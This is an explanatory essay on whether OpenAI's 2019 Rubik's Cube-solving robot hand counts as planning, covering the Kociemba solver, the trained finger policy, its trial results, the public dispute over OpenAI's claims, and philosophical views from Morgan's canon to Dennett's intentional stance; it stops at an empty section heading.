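# Whether a robot hand that solves a puzzle is planning

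## How the robot hand solved the cube

In October 2019 OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube without help from a second hand. Some viewers believed that the machine had reasoned its way through the puzzle, and others that it had only learned to move its fingers well. Their disagreement raises the wider question of when a machine that learned its behaviour through training counts as planning. Planning means choosing an action by considering possible future actions and their predicted consequences. A driver who turns into a side street because she expects a jam on the main road is planning, but one who brakes when the car in front brakes may not be.

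Whether the robot hand is planning is a question with three parts that need separate answers: who or what chose the face turns that solve the puzzle, whether the fingers' motion responds to what happens to the cube, and whether the fingers move as they do because of consequences further ahead.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) is the technical paper by the team that built the system. It describes how a conventional computer program, which involves no learning, works out which faces to turn. Neural networks that the team trained in simulation then locate the cube and move the fingers to make the turns. The team wrote that the key problem was "sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence". The hand was a commercial model, the Shadow Dexterous Hand. According to OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*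 (2019), that hardware had been around for 15 years and only the software approach was new.

### From the scrambled cube to a list of turns

A Rubik's Cube has 26 visible pieces and six faces that turn. The pieces can form about 43 quintillion arrangements, and the cube is solved when each face shows a single colour. A program needs the current arrangement to compute a solution. In most of the experiments, the hand held a Giiker cube, a commercial puzzle with built-in sensors and a Bluetooth link. The team modified it to measure the angle of each face to about 5 degrees instead of 90. Software that starts from a solved cube and tracks every turn can use those angles to work out where each piece is. Three cameras and a neural network that interpreted their images supplied the position and orientation of the whole cube.

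The solver is a program that takes the cube's arrangement and computes which face turns will solve it. OpenAI's team used an existing solver, which implements a method by Herbert Kociemba. Hardly anybody would dispute that this program plans. It contains exact rules for what each turn does to each piece, so it can work out the result of a turn without touching a cube. It tries sequences of turns, rejects those that don't work, and outputs a list only when it has found one that ends in the solved state.

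A solution is hard to find because there are so many possible sequences of moves. Each of the six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, which gives 18 possible first moves, and every further move multiplies the count by about thirteen. There are some 245 billion sequences of ten moves. Kociemba's method reduces the work by splitting the search into two phases. *The Two-Phase Algorithm Coordinates*, a page on his website, defines an intermediate class of arrangements, G1, as those that can be reached from a solved cube by turning the top and bottom faces freely and the other four faces only by half turns. In these arrangements, every corner and edge piece has its correct orientation, and the four edge pieces of the middle layer are somewhere within that layer. Phase 1 looks for turns that bring the scrambled cube into G1, and phase 2 looks for turns that solve it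 from there using only the restricted set of moves.

Phase 1 has to distinguish about 2.2 billion states (2,187 × 2,048 × 495), and phase 2 about 19.5 billion. The product of these two numbers is the 43 quintillion arrangements of the whole cube, so the method replaces one search through all of them with two much smaller searches. Precomputed tables shorten both. *Cube Explorer 5.01* (Kociemba, 2013) describes a program that tries sequences of increasing length and uses a table to look up how many moves remain. If that number is larger than the current attempt allows, the program abandons the sequence. After it finds a first solution, it keeps looking for shorter ones.

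The documentation of cube_solver, another implementation of the same method, contains a worked example. The scramble is L2 U R D' B2 D2 F B D, where each letter names a face (left, up, right, down, back, front), a bare letter means a clockwise quarter turn, an apostrophe a counter-clockwise one and a 2 a half turn. Phase 1 produces seven moves, D' F' B' U2 F2 D L. Phase 2 produces eleven, L2 F2 D2 L2 F2 U D L2 B2 D L2, in which only the up and down faces make quarter turns. The last move of phase 1 and the first of phase 2 turn the same face, so they merge into one, leaving seventeen moves. The shortest solution has nine and is the scramble in reverse. Longer solutions like this are typical of the method. According to its page, *kociemba*, the software library that OpenAI's team used, finds a "good enough" solution in a very short time, with no guarantee that it is the shortest. The extra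 moves hardly matter for a program, but they do for a robot hand because it could drop the cube during any of them.

The hand cannot directly carry out a list of face turns. Akkaya and colleagues found that turning the top face was far simpler than turning any other, so they translated the moves into two kinds of subgoal, or intermediate target. A rotation turns the top face by 90 degrees, and a flip moves the whole cube to bring a different face to the top. The move R becomes a flip that brings the right-hand face to the top, followed by one rotation. R2 becomes the same flip followed by two rotations. The system gives the hand one subgoal at a time, and the solver plays no further part.

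### From a subgoal to the fingers

The fingers are controlled by a policy, a trained function that turns what the robot senses, and any memory it has, into its next action. This policy is a neural network with about 14 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and it issues a new command 12.5 times a second.

At each step the network receives the positions of the five fingertips from a motion-capture system, and the position and orientation of the cube. It also receives a target, which consists of the orientation the cube should have and the angles its six faces should have once the present subgoal is complete, and the difference between the present state and that target. It receives no other input, so while the hand is turning the top face, the network has no information about which face comes next in the solver's list of subgoals.

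The policy also does not receive the colours of the stickers. Six face angles, rounded to the nearest quarter turn, can distinguish at most 4,096 states (four to the sixth power) out of the cube's 43 quintillion, so the policy cannot tell from these inputs whether the cube is nearly solved or thoroughly mixed. In principle it could use its memory to track past turns, but doing so would not have helped it in training.

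The policy's memory is a recurrent layer of 1,024 LSTM units whose activity carries over from one step to the next. It lets the policy respond to the recent past as well as the present, for example to how the cube slid when the fingers last pushed it. At each step, the policy chooses one of eleven possible position changes for each of 20 joints. The best policy took an average of 6.55 seconds for a flip and 11.79 seconds for a rotation. A rotation is a quarter turn of one face, and it takes nearly 150 successive commands. The solver determines none of these commands, and the second and third parts of the question concern them.

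Two terms from control engineering, replay and feedback control, help classify the policy. Replay means carrying out a stored sequence of movements regardless of what happens meanwhile, as a player piano does. Feedback control means continually correcting movement based on the sensed gap between the present state and the target. A thermostat does this with temperature, without planning. Both replay and feedback control can also be combined with planning. Much of the earlier work that Akkaya and colleagues review relied on planning in the full sense, in which a program used exact models of the hand and the object to compute a path for the fingers in advance. The robot then typically replayed the path without corrections, and failed if the model was inaccurate. Some of the older methods combined planning with feedback by computing a new plan repeatedly during the movement.

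OpenAI's policy is designed as a feedback controller. It receives the current gap between the cube and the target at every step, and it has no stored path for the fingers. The network may not use the information it receives, so the team's experiments with disturbed cubes and erased memory matter in judging whether the hand is only replaying movements. The solver searches over face turns, but the policy's design includes no similar search over finger movements. Each command comes from a single pass through the network. The design alone cannot show whether training can still produce something inside such a network that deserves to be called planning.

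### What the training rewarded

The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the policy act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. All the training took place in a physics simulator, not on the real hand. It ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice.

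What a system trained in this way becomes good at depends on the reward. Akkaya and colleagues used one with three terms, which for a single step comes to:

reward = (distance to the subgoal before the step − distance after it) + 5 if the hand reaches the subgoal − 20 if it drops the cube

The first term rewards progress. When the policy moves the cube away from its target and later brings it back, it loses and then regains about the same amount of reward. It can therefore loosen its grip, let the cube settle less favourably for a moment and try again from a better position, with little or no net loss. The penalty for dropping the cube equals the bonuses for four completed subgoals, and a drop also ends the practice run, which could otherwise continue to 50 subgoals.

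The team set the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, at 0.998 per step, so a reward *n* steps away counts for 0.998 to the power *n* of its value. At 12.5 steps a second, the weight falls to one half after about 28 seconds, longer than the best policy took on average for a flip and a rotation together. The rewards for the next two subgoals therefore counted substantially in evaluating the current finger movements. This created an incentive during training to use grips that would also help later, but it does not show whether the policy learned to do so.

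The incentive was also general, because the next subgoal was unpredictable during practice. The training program drew it at random after the hand had completed the previous one. If the faces of the cube were aligned, the program set a quarter turn of the top face with a probability of one half, clockwise or counter-clockwise at random. In all other cases, it set a flip to a random orientation with one face pointing up. The policy could at most learn to hold the cube in a way that suits turns and flips in general.

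No part of the reward therefore depended on solving the puzzle, and in 13,000 years of practice the simulated hand turned faces in no particular order. OpenAI's public announcement is less clear about this. It opens by describing a pair of neural networks trained "to solve the Rubik's Cube". In a footnote, OpenAI says the networks learned the face rotations and flips "as generated by Kociemba's algorithm", which a reader could take to mean that the solver supplied the training exercises. The training procedure listed in the technical paper doesn't include a solver, which was used after training, when there was a cube to solve.

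Training also used a second network, called the value network, which estimated how much reward was still to come from a given situation. It had access to the exact state of the simulation, including the velocities of all the parts, while the policy received only noisy measurements. Its estimates helped determine which actions the training reinforced. After training, the policy runs without the value network. Predicted consequences therefore shaped the policy during training, but no separate component predicts them while the real hand is moving.

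A policy trained in a simulator may come to depend on features of the simulation that reality does not share. To counter this, the team used automatic domain randomization, which varies the simulated world more widely as the policy improves. Training starts in a single world whose properties match measurements from the real robot. The procedure keeps a range for each property, such as the size of the cube, its friction or the delay between command and movement, and draws values from these ranges for the practice runs. Periodically, it sets one property to the edge of its range and counts how many subgoals the policy reaches. When 240 such results average at least 20 subgoals, it moves that edge outwards by a small step, and when they average 10 or fewer, it moves the edge back. By the end, the simulated cube measured between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres, and gravity lay between 6 and 14 metres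 per second squared, against about 9.8 on Earth. Akkaya and colleagues argue that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each of so many worlds, so it does better to infer the properties of the current cube and hand from the first movements, hold this information in its recurrent memory and adjust. Such a change of behaviour within a trial, with the weights fixed, is called adaptation.

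### Eighteen moves and ten trials

To measure performance, the team had each policy attempt the same sequence of moves ten times on the real hand. The first eight moves are L2 U2 R2 B D2 B2 D2 L2, all half turns except B. The remaining ten are F' D' R B F L U' F D' L2, all quarter turns except L2.

The team took the sequence at random from TNoodle, the program the World Cube Association uses to generate competition scrambles. Its eighteen moves consist of ten quarter turns and eight half turns. The half turns count double because the hand turns the top face by only 90 degrees at a time, so the sequence requires 26 rotations. No move turns the same face as the one before it, so the hand also has to flip the cube between moves, 17 times in all, which brings the total to 43 subgoals. At the best policy's average pace, the whole sequence would take about seven minutes and more than 5,000 commands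 to the joints.

In the trials, the operators put a solved cube into the hand, and the hand scrambled it. Akkaya and colleagues treat this as equivalent to solving, because going from solved to scrambled takes as many turns and flips as going back, though they note that the solved cube is slightly easier for the cameras to track. They chose this method because a solved cube is much easier to set up correctly. The published video starts from a random scramble instead.

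Scrambling and solving the cube are equally difficult for the policy only because it receives its face turns from elsewhere. If a system had to find its own turns, scrambling would be trivial, since almost any turns will do, and solving would be hard, so its success at scrambling a cube would not be evidence that it could solve one. In these trials even the solver was not needed, because a scrambling program supplied the list of turns. If the hand completed all 43 subgoals, the operators let the trial continue with the sequence in reverse, up to a limit of 50. In two trials the best policy got that far, and so it went from scrambling the cube to unscrambling it without anything in its inputs marking the change.

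A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one subgoal without reaching it. The team recorded how many subgoals the hand completed, and whether it got through at least half of the sequence (22 subgoals) or all of it (43).

| Training of the policy | Source of the face angles | Mean subgoals completed | Trials reaching half | Trials reaching all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
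| Hand-set variation, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomization, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomization, months, second-best policy | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic randomization, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

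Only the first two rows form a controlled comparison, with equal time and computing power. In that comparison, automatic randomization roughly doubled a very low score. The large improvement came with months of further training at four times the scale. The team also revised the simulation and the network during those months, so the improvement cannot be credited to the randomization alone.

The best policy's ten trials ended after 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 subgoals. Six trials (60%) reached the halfway mark and two (20%) completed the full sequence, but several ended close to those thresholds. One trial stopped a single subgoal short of the full sequence, two reached the halfway mark exactly, and another missed it by one. With only ten trials, both percentages have a wide margin of error.

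OpenAI announced that the hand solves the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for a "maximally difficult" scramble. The 60% is for the first 22 subgoals, the 15 rotations and seven flips that take the hand through the first eight moves, so it describes a cube mixed with 15 quarter turns. The 20% describes one mixed with 26. Calling that scramble "maximally difficult" goes further than the trials support. The hardest positions of a Rubik's Cube do need 26 quarter turns, but according to Akkaya and colleagues only about three positions are that hard, and a random scramble will practically never produce one. The test sequence was 26 quarter turns long, but the position it led to almost certainly had a shorter solution. The 20% is better read as the result for one ordinary competition scramble, retraced move by move. The difficulty for the hand depends on how many subgoals it must complete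 in a row without a drop, regardless of how deep the position is in the puzzle.

The last row of the table uses the same policy as the row above it and differs only in the sensing. The team replaced the cube that had built-in sensors with an ordinary one and used the cameras to estimate the face angles too. They cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the images would show how far a face had turned. The trials ended after 31, 25, 21, 18, 17, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 subgoals. Errors in the angle estimates are a plausible cause. On real images, the team's vision networks were off by 14 to 17 degrees on average for the top face, compared with about 6 for the sensors in the cube, and a face that is too far out of line blocks the faces at right angles to it from turning.

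## The view that the hand showed learned motion and no planning

The best policy completed all 43 subgoals in two of its ten trials, but a separate solver had chosen them. On one view this nearly answers the question, because any planning took place in the solver and the network had learned only how to move the fingers. The Next Web, a technology news site, summarized this view as "The hand just follows directions." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the most prominent critic of OpenAI's announcement, was more precise. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, an abridged essay in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, he wrote that the system had not learned "the cognitive aspects of cube-solving", meaning which faces to turn and when. Those choices came from an algorithm devised in 1992, which he called "innate, not learned".

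### The dispute of October 2019

OpenAI published its result on 15 October 2019. Boykis (2019), in *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*, quotes the tweet in which the company announced that it had "trained an AI system to solve the Rubik's Cube". Solving a cube can mean working out the turns or physically bringing the cube to its solved state. OpenAI's network did the second, but many readers thought the company was claiming the first.

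OpenAI had disclosed the solver. In the main text of the announcement, Akkaya and colleagues named Kociemba's algorithm as their means "for picking the solution steps", and their technical paper is even more explicit. But the video never mentions that the system has separate stages, according to a 2019 blog post by Alex Irpan, a robot-learning researcher. The narrator explains that the team does not tell the algorithm "how the hand needs to move the cube". This is true of the finger movements, but the algorithm was told which faces to turn. The Washington Post reported in a headline that the hand had learned to solve the puzzle "on its Own – Just Like A Human". It later issued a correction explaining that OpenAI's research concerned physical manipulation, not solving the puzzle.

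On 19 October Marcus tweeted an image with seven criticisms, which set OpenAI's statements beside what its team had done. Three of the seven made the same point about the solver, according to Exxact's *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), a computer vendor's defence of the work. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, lists the other main complaints as the 20% success rate on the hardest scrambles, the lack of any transfer to other objects, and the modifications to the hand and the cube. Marcus called the work impressive but wanted a different title, such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

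Two senior people at OpenAI answered him. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on 21 October that he was surprised and saddened by "all the bad faith criticism". Marcus replied the next day that his points were facts, and that he had been "championing nativism & hybrid models for 30 years". Nativism is the position that minds need built-in structure as well as learning, and a hybrid model combines neural networks with hand-written rules. OpenAI's system was arguably such a hybrid, so Marcus had little reason to object to the solver as engineering. He objected to a presentation that credited learning with both the solving and the hand's motion.

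Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, went through the criticisms one by one. He conceded that the results were weaker without the sensors in the cube and attributed this to the vision system. Marcus then claimed that the success rate for a full scramble with an ordinary cube was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published trials support Marcus's claim, since none of the ten camera-only trials completed the sequence. Irpan read the paper the same way. But a policy that succeeded one time in ten would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so Zaremba may have known of successes outside the published set.

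Several of these points have no bearing on planning. Dexterity doesn't require planning, and a system that plans well can still drop the cube because its cameras misjudge an angle. Only Marcus's point about the solver bears on the question. His defenders and critics agreed about the facts there but disagreed about whether the announcement had been candid.

Exxact's writer defended OpenAI's description of the work, arguing that the solver appeared prominently in both the announcement and the paper, and that another group had used similar language for similar work. The comparison is only half right. Li, Xi and colleagues (2019) also used "solve" in their title, *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand*, but they stated in the abstract that their method "separates planning and manipulation". The abstract of OpenAI's paper does not mention a solver. Irpan's judgement seems the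 fairest. He assumed at once that the team had used a solver, because doing without one would have been silly, but he expected people who only watched the video to be confused. He believed OpenAI had acted in good faith and had simplified too far. The sensors bothered him more, because he could not find any statement in the announcement that the 60% success rate depended on them.

Wiltz's article, written to clear up the confusion, repeats it at the end by saying that OpenAI taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube via simulation", although the training never rewarded a solved cube. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* offers a plausible reason for the mistake. People find the puzzle mentally demanding, so they give the robot extra credit without noticing. The article's author would have been more interested to see the robot lace a shoe, which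 needs nimble fingers and little thought.

### Why a trained reaction might be enough

The complaint about wording would hold even if the network planned every finger contact in detail, and OpenAI could have avoided it by adopting Marcus's title, without changing the network. So the claim that the policy does not plan needs a separate argument. Marcus wrote about the choice of which faces to turn and did not make that claim.

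All sides agree that the solver chose the face turns. Proponents of this view argue that a learned mapping from the cube's present state and the recent past to joint commands could have produced everything the fingers did. They add that when a simple process can explain a behaviour, one should not assume a more elaborate one without further evidence.

The rule, now called Morgan's canon, comes from animal psychology. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. One of his examples was his fox terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn to do this: the dog used to push his head between the railings at various places, one day happened to raise the latch, and over the following weeks gradually dropped the movements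 that achieved nothing. A visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that Tony understood latches. OpenAI's policy learned in a broadly similar way, by trying actions at random and repeating more often those that were rewarded. In both cases the finished performance looks like insight into a mechanism but can be explained more simply by how it was learned.

One difficulty for this argument is that the hand's movements seem to suit what comes later. The fingers let go of the cube, move to a new position and take hold again before they push. A good answer is that the search can happen in advance. For example, the smaller 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 arrangements, none more than 14 quarter turns from the solution. A program can start from the solved cube and work outward one turn at a time until it has covered every arrangement, recording for each the turn that leads one step closer to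 the solution. Only six different turns matter on this cube, because turning the top layer has the same effect on the puzzle as turning the bottom layer the other way. The whole table therefore fits into about 1.4 megabytes, less than a photograph from a phone.

A machine with this table solves any 2×2×2 cube by the shortest route. It looks up the cube's current arrangement, makes the turn listed beside it, and repeats until the cube is solved. It never considers future actions or predicts consequences, so it does not plan by the definition used here. Each turn still fits the turns that follow because the program that built the table did all the searching beforehand.

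Reinforcement learning can do something similar, though less systematically. The hand issued roughly five trillion commands during its simulated practice. The network may move a finger to a useful position because similar movements led to later rewards in practice, without predicting anything at the time, in which case the foresight would belong to the training process.

This argument shows that behaviour can suit the future without planning. It does not show that the network contains something like a table, and the full-sized cube gives a reason to doubt that it does. A table for the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements, at five bits each, would fill more than a million 20-terabyte hard drives, whereas a program that searches for the solution runs on an ordinary computer. The planner is much smaller than the table, although it ranks higher on Morgan's scale. "Simpler" can mean a lower kind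 of process or less to store, and for a task with enough different situations these two standards favour opposite explanations. Akkaya and colleagues argue that OpenAI's network was too small to memorise a response for every simulated world and must have learned something more general. That could be a general rule for reacting or a way of predicting what the cube will do.

### Other robots with a separate solver

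Li and colleagues, at Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, described the same division of labour in July 2019, three months before OpenAI did. They worked only in simulation, with a model of the same Shadow hand and the 2×2×2 cube. Their solver searches move sequences of increasing length, as Kociemba's program does, but always returns a shortest solution. Two small neural networks, trained separately, control the hand. One rotates the whole cube to bring the right layer to the top, and the other turns the top layer.

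The second network can turn the layer in one direction only. The team had trained a network for each of six possible turns and found the counter-clockwise turn of the top layer by far the most reliable, so the hand makes a clockwise turn by making three counter-clockwise ones. In 1,000 tests each, the network for rotating the cube succeeded 95.2% of the time and the network for turning the layer 92.3%. These rates are too low for a long sequence because errors accumulate. Li and colleagues therefore added a check after each action, so that the system repeats a failed rotation of the cube and computes a new solution after a wrong turn. Across 1,400 scrambles, the full system solved 90.3% of the cubes. Without the checks, it solved about 57% on average.

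Li and colleagues reported that the Tencent hand sometimes finished rotating the cube in a grip from which the next network could hardly begin, such as between thumb and first finger. They explained that "each stage only considers its own goal" and suggested training the first stage with a longer horizon. This failure is what one would expect if the fingers moved without regard for later steps. The Tencent system fits the view better than OpenAI's hand does, because OpenAI trained a single policy for flips and rotations, and the rewards for the next subgoals counted in its training.

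Later systems have kept the solver. *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025) describes a robot arm system in which a symbolic module computes the turns and a language model translates them into robot code. The system succeeded in 79% of real-world attempts. The fullest recent example is *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zürich, in which a four-legged robot used only its feet to solve a cube 40 centimetres wide and weighing 4.6 kilograms. The robot walks around the cube and flips it once to read all the colours. Kociemba's solver then computes the face turns, using no information about what the robot can do. Another program converts these turns into flips, layer turns and walks around the cube. Each flip moves the cube by about its own width, so this program also selects a sequence that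 keeps the cube inside a two-metre by two-metre square.

All of this planning takes place outside the trained networks. The team trained one policy to flip the cube forward, one to flip it backward and one to turn the upper layers counter-clockwise. In that turn, the right front foot pins the bottom layer while the left front foot pushes. The team obtained the clockwise turn by mirroring the inputs and outputs of the counter-clockwise policy. While running, each policy receives only depth images and sensor readings of the robot's own body. On the real robot, both flips succeeded in 15 of 15 trials, the counter-clockwise turn in 13 of 15 and the clockwise turn in 10 of 15.

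The robot completed all three attempted solves, each with about 30 steps over 8 to 9 minutes. This is better than the separate trials suggested. If each clockwise turn succeeded two times in three, as in those trials, five turns would all succeed only about 13% of the time. Amiet and colleagues observed that a flip usually straightened any layers that a previous turn had left slightly misaligned, so part of the reliability probably came from the cube itself. Three solves are also too few to establish a firm success rate.

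The same experiments support the claim that a robot can do much of the physical task by reacting to its current input. When the team removed the policies' memory, so that each command depended on the current input alone, success rates in simulation fell only from 99.7% to 97.6% for the backward flip, from 99.7% to 92.5% for the forward flip and from 99.0% to 89.3% for the turn. The policies without memory also still stopped when they had finished, even though a depth image does not show which coloured face is on top. To find out how, Amiet and colleagues reset either the robot or the cube after a success. The policy's responses suggested that the final position of the robot relative to the cube serves as the cue to stop. Morgan's canon favours this lower explanation over the idea that the robot keeps track of what it has done, and the reset tests provided evidence for it.

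The ETH robot also shows how designers can supply foresight. Each skill ends with the robot back in a standard stance, ready to walk or to begin the next skill. The team rewarded it during training for recovering this stance so that the skills could follow one another. The policy needs no information about what comes next, although an observer could read the stance as preparation for the next step. A large cube on the floor is easier in one respect than a small one in a hand, since the robot cannot drop it, and a hand may need memory or prediction more. Hands have also become much more reliable, and *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports success in around 99% of 300 attempted turns.

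Networks can also learn part of the puzzle-solving. DeepCubeA, a system from the University of California, Irvine, published in 2019, has no hand and works on a simulated cube. Its network learned to estimate how many moves separate an arrangement from the solved state. A conventional search program finds the moves by exploring possible sequences, and it uses the network's estimates to decide which arrangements to examine next, much as Kociemba's program uses its precomputed tables. According to UC Irvine's *AI solves a Rubik's cube without human help*, the system solved every test cube and found the shortest solution in 60% of cases.

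DeepCubeA is therefore nearly the opposite of the robot hand, since it plans in the full sense, using a learned component to do so, but moves nothing. The creators of its 2018 predecessor, DeepCube, called their approach a form of reasoning, relying on a definition quoted in MIT Technology Review, "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". By that standard Kociemba's program reasons too, though it has learned nothing. The 2019 dispute tended to merge the separate questions of whether a system learned and whether it plans.

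Engineers have practical reasons to keep the solver separate from the hand's controller. A Rubik's Cube has exact rules, so search can solve it reliably with little computation, whereas friction and slipping fingers don't follow such exact rules. Li and colleagues rejected a learned solver because it could not guarantee success or a solving time. Exxact's writer connects this division with Moravec's paradox, the observation from the 1980s that machines find logical tasks easier than perception and movement. Engineers' continued use of a separate solver is therefore good evidence about what works, but weak evidence about what a trained network could do without one.

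### What an outside solver leaves open

The best reply to this view accepts nearly all of it. The solver chose the face turns, whatever studies of the network find, but a list of face turns doesn't specify how the fingers should move. Similarly, a customer may tell movers which room each piece of furniture goes in, but the movers still have to work out how to get the sofa round the bend in the stairs. Irpan made the same point when he wrote that using a solver made none of the manipulation problems easier. By OpenAI's account, the team could solve the cube with a simulated hand in July 2017, two months after starting, but could not do so with a real hand until October 2019.

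Planning could also help with finger movements. The awkward grips in the Tencent simulation show that the way a hand finishes one movement can spoil the next, so a policy that predicted such consequences would have an advantage. OpenAI's policy could do this only to a limited extent, because it never receives the next subgoal in advance.

Morgan's canon cannot establish whether the policy makes such predictions. Morgan later added that the rule does not exclude a higher process if independent evidence shows the animal is capable of it. A trained reaction is a reasonable default explanation of the robot hand's motion, but nobody has confirmed it by analyzing the network's 14 million weights, and the existence of the solver does not make it more likely.

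## The view that planning is shown by what a system does

A second view of planning holds that goals, beliefs and plans are patterns in what a system does. On this view, an observer may credit a machine with a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour better than simpler descriptions can, whatever is inside the machine. Settling whether the policy reacts or predicts therefore does not require an analysis of the network's weights.

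### Dennett's three stances

The view owes most to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what an object will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the object's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the object will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out what the object ought to believe, given what it has been able to sense, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs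 to get what it wants.

All three stances work on OpenAI's robot hand. A physicist with enough time could compute every finger movement from the motors, the friction and the arithmetic in the network. An engineer can treat the hand as a controller built to reduce the difference between the cube's current state and its target state. Someone who knows nothing about the machine can suppose that it wants to rotate the top face another quarter turn, and predict that the fingers will push the face forward again if it slips back.

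The stance also helps to decide which goal to attribute to the hand. In the ten test trials, the operators started with a solved cube and the hand scrambled it. Attributing a desire to solve the cube, as a viewer of the video might, predicts the wrong behaviour in these trials, while attributing a desire to reach the current subgoal predicts the right behaviour in both the trials and the video. The behavioural view thus supports Marcus's conclusion that the network had not learned to solve the puzzle, without appealing to the solver's code.

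### Why defenders see no need for an inner fact

Dennett himself raised the objection that the stance fits everything. Even a lectern could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He answered that this doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do, since everyone already knew it would stay put, but that the stance helps a great deal with people, animals and chess computers. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can discount the rest.

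The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians know so much physics that they can predict every human movement from particles alone. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, which might suggest that these exist only in the eye of less intelligent beholders. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict how a stockbroker's fingers move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not know this unless they also saw him as someone who wants the shares. A quarter turn of a cube is similar. Many different sequences of the nearly 150 joint commands produce it, and a list of the commands the policy issued does not show which changes would alter the result. The worry about the beholder has persisted,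 and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes its title from it.

Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) made the idea of a real pattern more exact. It used pictures of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones along each row, forming black bars. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If random errors have changed a few dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough errors, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern. In the same way, "it wants the face turned" is a short description of many finger movements, with some exceptions when the hand fails. The criterion is still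 debated, for example in McAllister's chapter *Is any pattern nonreal?* (2026).

Dennett thought the inside of a system mattered too, and he expected people's brains to contain something like a language, because he could not see how else a finite brain could cope with so many different situations. But he treated this as a separate hypothesis from the claim that people's behaviour has a pattern, which anyone can confirm by making successful predictions. In his view, people would still have beliefs even if their brains turned out to contain no such language. He placed the thermostat at the bottom of the same scale as people, with a few crude belief-like states. More elaborate machines have richer ones, and he saw "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

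Extended to planning, the view would be that a system plans if the best way to predict its behavior is to suppose that it weighs future actions and their consequences. This leaves open how the system chooses its actions. Dennett says, for example, that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose a rook. The prediction would be the same whether the computer found that line by searching through future moves or had learned to avoid such captures without any search.

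### Agents and devices

Computer scientists have since turned the intentional stance into calculations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, defined two ways of describing a system. A device is a system described by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by the goal it pursues. The observer considers a large collection of each, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under every description, and takes a weighted average within each collection. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

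probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions and D the average under the device descriptions. In the ideal version, simpler descriptions count for more: each additional bit of length halves a description's weight.

To test the formula, Orseau and colleagues used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on only two facts, the kind of cell in front and the previous move, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The agents take a shortest route to one of the balloons, with some errors. The published likelihoods give the following odds.

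| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To another balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if agents may change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
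| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident and the longer path contains more evidence. The fourth and fifth rows describe the same moves, but the verdict reverses because the observer's list of possible agents differs. The method therefore compares only the descriptions an observer has thought of, and both may be poor, as they are for the random path.

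A high probability of being an agent is not evidence of planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. This network can play at a high level without the search through future moves that the complete program performs. They call it "entirely reactive", yet it is very easy to describe from the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. In the grid experiment, the experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, so the triangle planned nothing. The only planning was in the observer's software, which had to work out the best route to each balloon to tell whether the triangle was following one.

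### Changing what the actions do

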